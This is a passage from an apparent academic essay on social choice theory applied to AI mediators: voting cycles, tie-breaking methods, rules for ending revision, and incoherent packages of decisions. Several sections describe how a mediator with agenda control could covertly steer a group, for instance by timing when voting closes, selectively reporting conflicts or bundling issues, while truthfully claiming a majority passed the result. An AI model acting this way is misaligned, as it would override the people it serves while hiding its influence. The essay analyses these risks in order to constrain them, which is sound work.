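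List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested this in 2013 with data from deliberative polls. In these polls, organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them information and time to discuss the issue in small groups, and then survey them again (Revel and Pénigaud 2025, *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*). List and colleagues looked for the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked along the same line. In Condorcet's example this share is two-thirds, because any two of the three voters fit on a common line but all three do not.

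The share generally rose after deliberation. It rose more on issues that had received little public attention and among participants who appeared to have deliberated effectively. Participants did not generally come to agree more about which option was best, so the change was not just a by-product of consensus.

Others doubt that this effect is reliable. Valeria Ottonelli and Daniele Porello argued in 2013 that agreeing on a single dimension is itself very demanding and leaves little room for people who see the issue differently. In 2021 Soroush Rafiee Rad and Olivier Roy published computer simulations of people who revise their rankings after hearing one another's. Deliberation tended to create cycles when the simulated people were strongly attached to their own opinions.

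It is also unclear how much of the benefit carries over to an AI mediator. Revel and Pénigaud point out that participants in deliberative polls choose from a list the organisers drew up, while language models can work with opinions on anything. They also observe that few of the computational systems ask people to reflect much on their own position. Users of the Habermas Machine never talk to each other, though they do criticise its drafts. A mediator could try to create the missing structure by proposing a dimension itself, such as cost against quality. But it would then be defining the issues, and in the three-member committee a different definition changed the budget from 2 million to 5 million.

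### What a fixed rule does with a cycle

If members rank a list once and a formula counts the rankings, a cycle in the rankings can't prolong the voting. The formula still needs some way of choosing a winner when there is a cycle.

Two of the U.S. elections in Todd and Volić's collection had such a cycle. One was a 2022 school board race in Oakland, California. In head-to-head comparisons, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, compares chains of victories. A chain is as strong as its narrowest victory, and one candidate ranks above another if the strongest chain from the first to the second is stronger than any chain from the second to the first.

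| Comparison | Strongest chain forward | Strongest chain back |
|---|---|---|
| Hutchinson and Resnick | Hutchinson beats Resnick: 299 | Resnick beats Manigo, who beats Hutchinson: 46 |
| Hutchinson and Manigo | Hutchinson beats Resnick, who beats Manigo: 299 | Manigo beats Hutchinson: 46 |
| Resnick and Manigo | Resnick beats Manigo: 557 | Manigo beats Hutchinson, who beats Resnick: 46 |

Hutchinson wins. The method in effect sets aside the closest of the three results. Anyone with the ballots can repeat the calculation, and no further vote is needed.

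The outcome is still arbitrary in one respect, because it depended on a losing candidate. If Resnick had not stood, Manigo would have beaten Hutchinson. This happens in every three-way cycle under any method that follows the majority when there are only two options. Whichever option wins, a majority prefers one of the others, and that one would have won if the third had not been on the list.

Different methods can also produce different winners. Todd and Volić compared several on the 16 elections without a Condorcet winner. Schulze and two other well-known methods produced the same winner wherever ties didn't complicate the count. Todd and Volić's new method, BallotRank, adapted from Google's formula for ranking web pages, matched them in only six elections.

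Even naming a voting method may leave the mediator some discretion. In a Minneapolis council election in 2021, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. Setting aside the closest result would elect Arab, but Todd and Volić list Worlobah as the winner under the Schulze method. A likely reason is that some versions of the method measure a victory by the number of voters on the winning side rather than the margin. The two measures can differ when people leave some candidates unranked. To remove this discretion, a group would have to specify which measure to use.

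Small groups also need a rule for ties. In the three-member committee's cycle of (1,1), (2,2) and (0.8,2.2), each budget loses to the next by two votes to one, and the last loses to the first by the same margin, so the Schulze method ranks all three equally. The members could agree beforehand to settle a tie by keeping the status quo, (1,1), or by drawing lots.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues favour a more refined lottery, called a maximal lottery. They argue that when preferences form a cycle, always giving the same answer favours one option that is no better than the rest. A maximal lottery sets each option's chance so that no single option or other lottery would, on average, win more votes against it than it lost. A Condorcet winner gets a 100% chance. In a three-way cycle, each option's chance is proportional to the margin between the other two. In Oakland this would have given Hutchinson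 a 62% chance, Manigo 33% and Resnick 5%. The Schulze method places Resnick above Manigo, so two carefully designed methods differ on who came second. Few people would want to fill a school board seat by lottery, but it might be a reasonable way to choose between similar drafts.

### Whether a mediator would choose less arbitrarily

A defender of agenda control might reply that if the choice within a cycle is arbitrary anyway, a thoughtful mediator should make it. The mediator can't appeal to what the majority wants, because some majority will object to any choice. It needs another standard. For the committee's three budgets, there are two obvious ones:

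| Budget | Total distance from the three ideal points | Distance for the worst-off member |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 7.41 | 3.00 |
| (2,2) | 7.30 | 2.83 |
| (0.8,2.2) | 7.57 | 3.42 |

Both standards favour (2,2), so there can be a good reason to choose one option in a cycle over the others. But members who accept either standard can write it down in advance as a tie-breaking rule. If they don't accept it, it is hard to see why the mediator should apply it for them.

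When the two standards conflict, giving the mediator discretion makes things worse. In Du's experiments, the standard that prevailed depended on the model and sometimes changed when the same model answered again. A fixed formula may favour one option arbitrarily, but it will favour the same option whoever applies it, and the members can adopt it before they know whom it will help.

The best argument for discretion is that people can exploit a known formula. Suppose the list contains only (1,1) and (2,2), and ties leave the status quo, (1,1), in place. B and C will pass (2,2). A, who dislikes it, can ask the mediator to add (0.8,2.2), which beats (2,2) but loses to (1,1). The three options now tie, so (1,1) survives. A has created a cycle on purpose, and an AI system would let A find the right draft in seconds.

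A mediator with discretion could refuse to list A's draft, but it would have trouble justifying the refusal, because C likes (0.8,2.2) best of the three budgets and could have submitted it sincerely. A rule that breaks ties by total distance works better, because (2,2) then wins with or without A's draft. That rule depends on members being honest about their ideal points, and someone will eventually find a way to exploit it too. The members can then change the rule for the next decision, which is easier than working out whether a mediator's judgement has been fair.

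A mediator can also report the cycle without exercising any discretion. It could show the members that no draft beats all the others, which majorities prefer which drafts, and how close each comparison was. Revel and Pénigaud argue that a group has no single collective will apart from the procedure used to find it, and that AI-generated summaries should guide people's decisions without binding them. Both points apply well to the draft a formula picks from a cycle. Members who see the cycle might accept the formula's choice or ask for another draft.

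## Endless revision and the rules that stop it

A formula can pick a winner from one set of ballots, but members who dislike the result can ask the mediator for new drafts and another vote. A majority cycle is one thing that can keep the revisions going, as Rubinstein noted in *Stability of Decision Systems under Majority Rule* (1980).

Revision can also continue without a cycle, because people change their minds or think of something to add. Suppose the residents of a building vote yes or no on each paragraph of their house rules. A single paragraph can't produce a cycle, since it is either in the document or out. But if three residents support a paragraph on quiet hours and two oppose it, one supporter can remove it by changing sides and restore it next month by changing back.

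### Why a document may never settle

*A Dynamic Approach to Collaborative Document Writing* (Finanser and Talmon, 2025) studies how groups write a document when anyone can propose a paragraph, vote for or against one, or withdraw a vote at any time. A rule uses the list of these events so far to determine which paragraphs the document contains.

Finanser and Talmon want the document to satisfy people. They define a member's satisfaction as the share of that member's paragraph votes that the document matches. Someone who voted on four paragraphs and got their way on three scores 0.75. The group's satisfaction is the sum of its members' scores.

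They also want the document to settle. They call a rule stable if, from any point in the process, some further series of events would fix the document for good, whatever anyone did afterwards. This requirement is weak, because settling only has to be possible.

Even so, no rule can both maximise satisfaction and be stable. To maximise satisfaction, a rule must divide each member's influence equally among the paragraphs that member has voted on, and include a paragraph whenever support for it outweighs opposition. Suppose such a rule has produced a supposedly final document. If everyone who voted for one of its paragraphs now votes against it, the rule must remove that paragraph. If the document is empty, the rule must add a new paragraph once members vote for it, so in either case the document was not final.

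Giving up on maximum satisfaction isn't enough to solve the problem. Finanser and Talmon also prove that a rule can't be stable if it depends only on people's current votes and could produce any document, given the right votes. Their proof works by undoing everything:

1. Suppose the document has settled permanently as version P.
2. Everyone withdraws all their votes, so the current votes look the same as before anyone took part.
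3. People then cast the votes that would have produced a different version, Q, if they had been the first votes.
4. The rule depends only on current votes, so the document is now Q, and P was not permanent.

Requiring 70% approval for every paragraph therefore can't guarantee a final document either. A rule that does guarantee one must depend on the history, such as how many votes people have cast.

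The same conflict arises when a mediator has agenda control, because a mediator that decides which paragraphs to include is also turning a list of events into a document. If it always includes what current votes favour, the document can always change, so a mediator that guarantees a final version must overrule people if they later want something different.

### Cut-offs and rising bars

The simplest way to use the history is a hard cut-off, such as counting the first 150 events and ignoring the rest. This guarantees a final document but gives a lot of power to whoever acts first. Finanser and Talmon describe a rule that counts only seven events, so one person who quickly casts seven votes shuts everyone else out. They still see a use for cut-offs when a group has to act by a deadline, as with some budgets.

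This weakness comes from counting events. Flooding the process with votes can't bring a calendar deadline forward. It also can't trigger a cut-off based on the number of different participants, if nobody can register twice.

Finanser and Talmon's other remedy is a bar that rises over time. It gives each paragraph a score,

F = x · e^(−tα(1−x)),

where x is the share of votes on the paragraph that are in favour, t is the number of events so far, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the bar rises. A paragraph is in the document if its score is at least 0.5.

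Take a paragraph with three votes for and two against, so that x = 0.6. With α = 0.1, after 16 events the exponent is −16 × 0.1 × 0.4 = −0.64. Since e^(−0.64) is about 0.527, the score is 0.6 × 0.527 = 0.316, and the paragraph is out even though most people who voted on it support it. With these settings, 60% approval stops being enough at the fifth event. The bar continues to rise as follows:

| Events so far | Approval needed |
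|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 61% |
| 16 | 75% |
| 50 | 89% |
| 100 | 94% |
| 300 | 98% |

The rising approval threshold also applies to paragraphs already in the document. The paragraph with 60% approval is eventually removed even if nobody changes their vote, so for a while the rule itself causes revisions. If all twenty members of a group vote on a paragraph, a single objection is enough to remove it after about 130 events. The process gradually moves from majority rule towards unanimity, and the group ends up with only the paragraphs that nobody objects to.

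The rising bar also leaves some room for late amendments, as Finanser and Talmon intended. A new paragraph with one vote in favour and none against has x = 1, so its score is 1 however late it arrives. They consider requiring a minimum level of approval, which would keep out a paragraph with only one supporter.

Flooding is still a problem, because each event raises the approval that every paragraph needs. Someone who wants to remove a paragraph that has 75% approval can do it without persuading anybody, by casting and withdrawing votes on other paragraphs until the count reaches 17 events, when 75% is no longer enough.

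### Simulated and real revision

Finanser and Talmon compared the rules in simulations, measuring stability as the share of events that left the document unchanged. In one set, 20 simulated people proposed paragraphs and voted at random over 300 events. Rules that used only current votes produced high satisfaction and low stability, while hard cut-offs produced low satisfaction and high stability. With a rising bar, stability increased over time while satisfaction fell.

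In other simulations, where people had opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, groups with two opposing camps could be more satisfied than groups with one cluster of opinion, but their documents were less stable. Finanser and Talmon also had GPT-4o-mini play residents writing a city's climate policy. Larger groups were more satisfied but had less stable documents, and shorter runs tended to produce more stable ones.

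In one example with 20 of these simulated residents, 50 events and a 70% threshold, the final document had two paragraphs. The paragraph on community gardens had 12 votes for and 5 against. The paragraph on gardening workshops had 3 votes for and none against, and the other 17 residents had expressed no view on it. A document can therefore have little support even if it satisfies the people who voted on it.

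The simulations illustrate the trade-off well, but they don't show how often real people revise. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a public platform where AI agents deliberate for their users. Deliberation there has no rounds and no automatic end. Agents write and rank statements, and the platform recalculates the winner whenever an agent adds a statement or a user edits a contribution. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through a platform-hosted agent, only 8 had ever revised one.

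People may therefore be much less inclined to revise endlessly than the theory allows, although these users may not have been paying attention. On a platform like this, endless revision seems more likely to come from the agents, which can keep joining deliberations and adding statements while their users are busy.

### A fixed number of rounds

Setting the number of rounds in advance stops endless revision, whatever its cause. In the Habermas Machine, for instance, participants have one round of critiques and then take a final vote between the first winning statement and the revised one. However, a group may have to stop while most of its members still want a change.

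The number of rounds can also affect the result. Suppose the three-member committee's first draft is (2,2), and each revision follows the cycle. After one revision, the last vote is between (2,2) and (0.8,2.2), and A and C choose (0.8,2.2). After two revisions, the draft is (1,1), and in the last vote B and C go back to (2,2). The last vote ensures that the group doesn't finish with a budget that a majority likes less than the first draft, but one extra round still changes which budget is chosen. Members should therefore agree on the number of rounds before they see any drafts.

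Somebody also has to decide what each round is about. *Beyond Moderation*, a working paper on online political discussion, describes a system in which participants vote on AI-written consensus statements between rounds and the AI then proposes what to focus on next. Participants preferred the resulting conversations and outcomes, and the effects were strongest among those who began with the most extreme views. But if there are only three rounds and the mediator devotes all of them to buses, the group never discusses parks. A list of topics fixed in advance would prevent this, but it would leave out any new issue that came up in discussion.

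### Refusing small changes

In *The General Irrelevance of the General Impossibility Theorem*, Tullock (1967) argued that cycles would matter little in large groups. Once a decision was near the centre of opinion, only very similar proposals could still beat it. At that point, Tullock wrote, "most voters will feel that new proposals are splitting hairs", and they would vote to adjourn.

Tovey (1991) proved a version of this in *The Instability of Instability*. In Tovey's model, every proposal must be at least a distance ε from the current outcome, and voters' ideal points are independent draws from a "centred" distribution. With two issues, a distribution is centred if there is a point such that any straight line that misses it has less than half of the population on the side away from that point. A bell-shaped spread of opinion and an even spread over a rectangle are both centred. The chance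 that a stable outcome exists then approaches certainty as the number of voters grows, however small ε is.

The theorem doesn't show that voting will reach the stable outcome. Small groups also need a much larger ε. In the three-member committee, the budget that takes the smallest ban to stabilise is the centre of the yolk, at about (1.65,1.65). It can lose to budgets almost 2.4 away, so the ban would have to cover every change smaller than 2.4. This would block each step in the original cycle, but it would also stop the members from moving 1 million from parks to buses, while still letting them move from (1,1) to (3.9,3.9).

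There is an obvious way to measure the size of a change to a budget, but with text someone has to judge which changes are small. Replacing "may" with "must" changes one word but could matter more than rewriting a page. A mediator that makes this judgement can block an amendment by calling it trivial, so a group that bans small changes might let a majority overrule the mediator.

Tovey gets the same result without a ban by assuming that people support a change only if it is better for them by some minimum amount. In the committee, (1.65,1.65) can't lose if members vote only for changes that bring the budget at least about 0.33 closer to what they want. A minimum like this is plausible because reading a proposal and adapting to a new decision both take effort.

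An AI mediator removes most of the work of writing a counter-proposal, but members still have to read it, compare it with the current draft and vote. If they care little about the difference, some will stop doing so, which weakens the claim that AI drafting will lead to endless revision.

### Requiring more than a majority

A group can also make decisions harder to replace by requiring a supermajority. *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives* (Greenberg 1979) calculates how large the supermajority must be to guarantee a stable outcome. If n people with continuous and convex preferences decide on m issues, the number of votes needed to replace an outcome must be greater than mn/(m+1). Convexity means, roughly, that someone who finds two outcomes acceptable also accepts any mixture of them. If people instead choose from a list of T options, the number must be greater than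 (T−1)n/T, with no restriction on how they rank the options.

Two issues therefore require more than two-thirds of the votes, and nine issues require more than 90%. Condorcet's example shows why the thresholds for lists are so high. Each of its three options loses to another by two votes to one, so only a threshold above two-thirds can break the cycle. Likewise, ten voters can rank ten options so that each option loses to another by nine votes to one. For a list of 32 drafts, the threshold is about 97%, which means unanimity in any group of 32 or fewer.

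The three-member committee also needs unanimity, because with two issues the threshold must be more than two-thirds, and two votes out of three are exactly two-thirds. If the committee starts with no budget, A, who wants to spend nothing, can block any spending alone.

In 1988 the economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff proved that a lower threshold, 64%, is enough for any number of issues under two assumptions. People prefer outcomes closer to their ideal points, and these points form a single broad mound without separate clusters (mathematically, their density is concave). No proposal can then win 64% of the vote against the average of all the ideal points. Coggins and Perali (1998), in *Sixty-Four Percent Majority Rule in Ducal Venice*, point out that Venice elected its doge by a supermajority consistent with this formula, under a procedure developed in 1268.

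Real opinions don't always form a single mound. Tovey describes data on the 1985 U.S. Senate with two large opposing peaks and a smaller one between them. The 64% result also requires a large number of voters. In a committee of three, two votes are 67%, so a 64% rule is the same as simple majority rule.

A supermajority rule protects whatever counts as the current outcome, so the group should settle what that is before the mediator writes anything. If a mediator's draft takes effect unless 64% of members vote to replace it, a draft that 60% of them dislike would survive. If the draft instead needs 64% of the vote to replace the old status quo, the same rule restrains the mediator.

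### Stopping when enough people agree

Another approach is to look for a proposal that many people prefer to the status quo, and stop once they have gathered behind it. *United for Change* (Elkind, Grossi and colleagues, 2020) models this as a process in which people form coalitions around proposals, joining a coalition only if they prefer its proposal to the status quo. Two coalitions can also compromise on a new proposal. Members of either one who like it leave to support it together, as long as the new coalition is larger than each of the old ones.

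With n people, this process always ends after at most n^n compromises. With simpler moves, such as one whole coalition joining another, it ends within n² steps. If every point in the policy space is available as a compromise, the process also finds a proposal that the largest possible number of people prefer to the status quo. Yes-or-no issues leave less room for compromise, so more than two coalitions may have to negotiate at once. Three issues can require three coalitions, and four issues can require five. All these results assume that people are honest about which proposals they prefer to the status quo.

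Several proposals can tie for the most support, though. No budget is better than the status quo of (1,1) for all three committee members, so a coalition can have at most two. B and C could agree on (2,2), A and B on (1.2,0.3), or A and C on (0.3,1.2). The process ends as soon as one pair agrees. Spending is 4 million in the first case and 1.5 million in the other two, so whoever decides which members talk first can determine the budget.

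Elkind and colleagues leave open who finds the compromises. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) gives this job to an AI mediator. At each step, the mediator chooses two coalitions and proposes a text to them. The process stops when one coalition has a majority. In the paper's implementation, a formula chooses the coalitions partly at random. A language model then writes ten sentences that combine the two coalitions' positions, and the program picks the sentence closest in meaning to the average of the two positions, weighted by coalition size.

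Briman and colleagues tested several mediators on simulated groups that were agreeing on a sentence about global warming. They used GPT-3.5, and two other models gave similar patterns:

| What the mediator proposed | Average rounds to reach a majority |
|---|---|
| The best of ten combined sentences | 4.8 |
| One combined sentence | 7.5 |
| A random sentence | 41.8 |

The best of three ten-sentence prompts produced the first figure, and the other two took 5.1 and 5.5 rounds. Good drafting saves time, but some groups had not reached a majority after 10,000 rounds. This happened when members rejected anything worse for them than the status quo and could leave a coalition only if enough colleagues also approved the new proposal. The simulated members judged sentences by a numerical measure of similarity, so the results don't show whether real people would accept the compromises.

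Stopping at the first majority can leave out people who would also have agreed. In one of Briman and colleagues' examples, three people's ideal texts are much closer to one another than to the status quo. The mediator proposes a compromise to the second and third, both accept, and the process stops. The first person would also have preferred that compromise to the status quo, but is never asked. In Elkind and colleagues' version, the process would have continued until all three supported the same text.

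If the mediator had approached the first and second people instead, it could have stopped with a text between their positions. A rule requiring it to offer any successful compromise to everyone before stopping would include the person left out, but the text would still depend on which two people it approached first.

### Bargaining in random pairs

Choosing the negotiators by lot would take that decision away from the mediator. Fain, Goel and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice*, propose a procedure that does this:

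1. One person's ideal outcome serves as the first fallback.
2. Two people, drawn at random, try to agree on an outcome. If they fail, the fallback stands.
3. The result becomes the fallback for the next random pair.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, the latest result is the group's decision.

Fain and colleagues assume that each pair chooses the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over the fallback. They get their strongest results for a family of structures called median graphs. One example is a grid of budgets in whole millions, where the distance between two budgets is the number of 1-million steps between them. On such a grid, each pair agrees on the median of their two ideal points and the fallback.

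Suppose the fallback is C's ideal point, (1,4), and the draw picks A and B. They then agree on the median of all three members' ideal points, (1,1), which is also the budget that the germaneness rule produced. Any two different members drawn later will keep it.

On median graphs, after enough rounds, the expected total distance between people's ideal points and the result is at most about 1.208 times the minimum possible. This ratio falls below 1.22 within nine rounds, which involve at most 20 people however large the group is. For more general kinds of distance, the expected total is at most three times the minimum.

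The stronger guarantee doesn't help with cycles because it applies to median graphs, which always have a Condorcet winner. When members judge budgets by straight-line distance, as in the rest of the committee example, there is no Condorcet winner and only the guarantee of three times the minimum applies. In a large group, most people take no part in the bargaining, and nobody votes on the result. An AI mediator that helps each pair find an agreement can still influence what they agree on.

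### Choosing the moment to stop

Suppose a mediator's only power is to close the voting, while the committee members make all the proposals, which follow the cycle from (1,1) to (2,2) to (0.8,2.2) and back. A mediator that wants low spending can close the voting once (1,1) passes, and one that wants to help the worst-off member can do so once (2,2) passes. Either would have to wait for at most two votes, and could truthfully say that the members proposed the winning budget and a majority passed it.

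Timing can also matter when there is no cycle. If support for a paragraph keeps moving between 49% and 51%, whoever closes the vote can decide whether it stays in. Suppose one round in ten of random bargaining ends with a result the mediator likes. If the members fix the last round in advance, the mediator has a 10% chance of getting such a result. If it can stop after any of the first 20 rounds, the chance rises to 88%, assuming the rounds are independent. In practice each result affects the next, so the figure would differ.

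Low and colleagues' platform lets the person who creates a deliberation close it manually. The creator could wait until a statement they like is winning, then close the deliberation.

Letting the members vote on when to stop takes the choice away from the mediator, but it may not end the process. At every point in the committee's cycle, two members would gain from the next step. If the members look only one step ahead, they will never vote to adjourn.

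A deadline fixed in advance ends the revision. But members who know which vote is last may compete to make the final proposal, because in the cycle whoever makes it can decide the budget. The group could choose the last proposer by lot, or draw the closing time at random so that nobody knows which vote will be final. A mediator can run either draw without exercising discretion, as long as the members can check it.

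## Incoherent packages and who may repair them

A group can follow every rule described so far and still adopt a plan that it can't carry out. Voting on one issue at a time prevents cycling, and a deadline ends revision, but neither ensures that the decisions are compatible. The case for giving a mediator power over the agenda is strongest when decisions conflict, because someone has to notice the conflict and the plan then has to change.

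### Two projects and no tax

Suppose a town has enough money for either a new park or a new bus depot. It can build both only if it raises a tax. Three members vote on the three questions separately:

| | Build the park | Build the depot | Raise the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | yes | no | no |
| Member 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member has a plan that the town can afford, but the majority decisions together commit the town to two projects when it has money for only one.

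At least one of these decisions has to change. If the group raises the tax, it adopts member 1's plan; if it drops the depot, member 2's; and if it drops the park, member 3's. Each repair overrules two of the three members on one question, so whoever makes the repair decides which member gets everything they asked for.

The germaneness rule, which limits each motion to one issue, doesn't help much. Suppose the group also forbids any motion that would leave the town short of money, and members prefer whichever plan matches more of their three answers. If the town starts with neither project, the first one proposed passes two to one. The other project is then unaffordable, and a motion to raise the tax fails because members 2 and 3 oppose it. The town therefore gets only the park or only the depot, whichever was proposed first. If it had started with both projects and the tax, it would have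 kept all three.

In the earlier example of parks and buses, the order of the motions made no difference, because the committee could combine any parks figure with any buses figure. Here the budget excludes one combination. There are now three equilibria, and the rules don't determine which one the committee reaches. This is a different problem from the fragility that Dion found in Shepsle's result, because an equilibrium still exists. Shepsle's assumption of separable preferences is also doubtful here. Member 1 wants the tax to pay for two projects and would have little reason to vote for it if only the park were going ahead.

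### The same votes in a courtroom

Legal scholars noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) discusses a case in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge finds that both are true, a second finds only a valid contract, and a third finds only a breach. The judges' votes match the town's, with a majority for each of the two findings and a majority against liability.

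The court can let the majority findings determine the verdict, which makes the defendant liable, or it can count the judges' verdicts, which makes the defendant not liable. List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma. In another of their examples, three employees who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee thinks a different condition is not met, so all three oppose giving up the pay rise, even though a majority thinks each condition is met.

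A cleverer way of counting votes would not remove the problem. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can do all of the following:

- accept any set of views, as long as each member's own views are consistent
- give every member equal weight
- settle each question by the votes on that question alone, in the same way for every question
- always produce a complete and consistent set of answers

The town's votes show why. "Build the park", "build the depot" and "don't build both" each have two supporters out of three, so a procedure that treats members and questions equally must accept all three statements or reject all three. Both outcomes are contradictory. Accepting the first two statements means building both projects, which the third rules out. Rejecting the third also means building both, even though the first two were rejected.

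Every repair means giving up something on this list. One option is to stop requiring a complete set of answers and accept a statement only if a large enough majority supports it. With k questions, the share in favour must be greater than (k−1)/k. The town has four questions if we count whether the two projects require the tax, so the threshold is more than three-quarters. This works because fewer than a quarter of the members then reject any one accepted statement, so at least one member accepts all of them, and that member's views are consistent. But a group of three would need unanimity, and its members all agree only that the two projects require the tax, so the group would stay consistent but decide nothing about the projects or the tax itself.

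### Winning combinations that nobody chose

Nobody in the town voted for the combination of two projects and no tax. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) shows that when people vote on several proposals at once, the winning combination can be the one the fewest voters chose. A draft of this work (Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker) reports that when Los Angeles County voters faced 28 statewide propositions in November 1990, none of about 1.8 million ballots matched the winning side on all 28.

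That isn't very surprising, since there are about 268 million ways to answer 28 yes-or-no questions. Three related propositions on environmental bonds are better evidence. County voters approved two and rejected the third, but fewer than 6% of them had voted that way. This was only the fifth most common of the eight possible combinations, while 26% had voted for all three bonds and 25% against all three.

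A combination that nobody chose isn't necessarily bad. The germaneness rule produced a budget of (1,1), which was no member's ideal point either. Brams and colleagues also prove that the winners of separate votes, taken together, agree with the voters' answers more often than any other combination does. In the town, two projects without a tax matches six of the members' nine answers, one more than the best affordable plans, but the town can't pay for it. A mediator therefore has much more reason to step in when decisions conflict than when they merely form an unusual combination.

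Brams and colleagues also connect this paradox to majority cycles. We could ask Condorcet's three voters whether x is better than y, y better than z, and z better than x. A majority says yes to each question, although no voter says yes to all three. A majority cycle is therefore an incoherent package of answers about which option is better.

### Deciding some questions first

One repair is to vote in a fixed order and let earlier decisions bind later ones. It always produces a consistent plan, and a mediator can apply it without judgement. The town would get these results:

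| Order of the questions | Plan adopted | Whose plan it is |
|---|---|---|
| Park, depot, tax | Both projects and the tax | Member 1's |
| Depot, park, tax | Both projects and the tax | Member 1's |
| Park, tax, depot | Park only | Member 2's |
| Tax, park, depot | Park only | Member 2's |
| Depot, tax, park | Depot only | Member 3's |
| Tax, depot, park | Depot only | Member 3's |

The group overrules its majority on whichever question comes last, so a mediator that chooses the order can give any one of the three members their whole plan while still following the rule and counting every vote correctly.

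List (2004), in *A model of path-dependence in decisions over multiple propositions*, proves that if a procedure gives everyone equal weight and always answers every question, the order of the questions will matter for some sets of views. In an example from a 2002 working-paper version, the three members of a government each want to raise spending on a different two of education, health care and defence. All three oppose a tax rise, and all accept that raising spending on all three areas would require one. If they vote on the tax first, they reject it, approve more money for education and health care, and then have to reject more for defence. If they vote on it last, they have already approved all three increases and must adopt a tax rise they all oppose.

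Fixing the order in advance takes this power away from the mediator, but members can still exploit the order. List points out that when the tax vote comes first and defence last, a member who cares most about defence can vote against health care, which they also support, so that it fails and leaves room for defence. If the order could not affect the result, nobody would gain by misreporting their views this way. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue* proves that when perfectly rational voters settle yes-or-no issues in sequence, the result can be one that nearly all of them rank close to the bottom, and that changing the order can't always prevent this.

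Some orders are easier to defend than others. A town might reasonably decide how much money it has before it decides how to spend it, which puts the tax first. But the order of the park and the depot still determines which gets built, and no principle of good budgeting settles that order, though the group could draw lots for it.

Questions don't always have an obvious order either. List and Pettit observe that what one person treats as a premise, another may treat as a conclusion. Member 1 might think the town should choose its projects and then raise whatever they cost, while Members 2 and 3 might think the town should set the tax rate first. A mediator that presents its order as the logical one takes a side in this disagreement.

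The order stops mattering if the members can stand in a line so that, on every question, all those in favour are on one side of all those against. With an odd number of members, the majority answer is then always the middle member's answer, and because that member is consistent, so is the group. The town's three members can't form such a line, because each is alone on one question, anyone alone on a question has to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends. Discussion might change their views enough to make a line possible, much as it sometimes makes preferences single-peaked, but no rule can guarantee this.

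### Voting on packages and choosing the bundles

The members could instead vote on complete plans. The town's three questions have eight possible combinations of answers, and seven are affordable, so a mediator could list all seven without using any judgement. But if each member votes for their favourite, three plans get one vote each, and the group needs a rule for breaking the tie.

Listing every plan also quickly becomes impossible, because each extra yes-or-no question doubles the number of plans. Brams and colleagues suggest letting people approve as many packages as they like, or rank them, but acknowledge that more than about eight packages would be a burden. Somebody then has to choose which packages go on the list.

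This choice can decide the outcome. Suppose a mediator offers the town a single bundle of both projects and the tax, and the alternative is to build nothing. Members 2 and 3 must each accept a tax they oppose or lose the project they want. If each cares more about the project, the bundle passes unanimously, although the tax alone would have failed by two votes to one. The mediator could instead have offered only the park, which members 1 and 2 would have passed. It could also have added something unrelated that it favoured, as long as two members still preferred the bundle to building nothing.

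A group can limit this power by deciding which issues belong together before anyone has stated a position. The town might require any project beyond its current funds to include a way to pay for it. Once the park has passed, a motion for the depot would have to include the tax. Member 1 would support it and member 2 would oppose it, so the result would depend on whether member 3 wants the depot enough to accept the tax, which separate votes on the depot and the tax would not reveal.

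Whoever writes such a rule still has influence, but it is hard to use it to get a particular result without knowing what people want. An AI mediator that groups the issues after reading everyone's opinions has that information. Grouping the issues early, however, means missing some of the links between them. Nobody may realise that the depot needs a wider road until an engineer mentions it in the third meeting, and then the group needs a way to deal with a conflict it didn't foresee.

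### Pointing out a conflict and resolving it

A mediator can do this by pointing out the conflict and asking the group to vote again. This takes only a little discretion, since anyone can check whether two projects cost more than the town has. Conflicts in a text are harder to identify. The residents writing their house rules might adopt one paragraph that bans dogs and another that requires dogs to be on a lead in the hallway. This could be a contradiction, or the second paragraph could be for visitors. Finanser and Talmon studied rules that assess each paragraph separately, which could let both in, and they leave rules that assess several paragraphs together to future research.

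If the mediator is wrong about a conflict, the group loses the time it takes to vote on it, and the original decisions can stand. A more serious worry is that the mediator might report only conflicts involving decisions it would like to reopen. Letting any member report conflicts too would help, as would limiting the new vote to the decisions in question.

The wording of the report also matters. "The town can't afford both projects without the tax. Should we raise it?" makes member 1's plan the default, much as Gemini's question about the orphans set a default in the charity experiment. A neutral report would list all three repairs in random order. Du found that models hand a choice of method back to users when told to, which suggests that a mediator could follow an instruction to write such a report, at least in simple cases. If the members still split three ways, the group could draw lots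 among the repairs so that the mediator doesn't have to choose.

A mediator that resolves the conflict itself has far more power. List and Pettit describe a limited version, in which an authority may decide only when the members' votes contradict each other, and members may appeal. They compare this authority to a company's directors, whom shareholders can overrule. This is the most attractive form of the coherence argument, because the mediator would have no say over the great majority of decisions. In the town, however, this power would decide the outcome, since choosing a repair means choosing a member's plan. An appeal might not achieve much, because members 2 and 3 could agree that the tax should not go up and still disagree about which project to drop.

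The danger grows if the same mediator also writes the questions. The town's votes conflict only because it asked about the tax separately. A mediator that can split questions this way and then resolve the resulting conflicts has something close to agenda control, even if its formal power is limited to resolving contradictions. A group that wants a mediator to have that power should have someone else write the questions.

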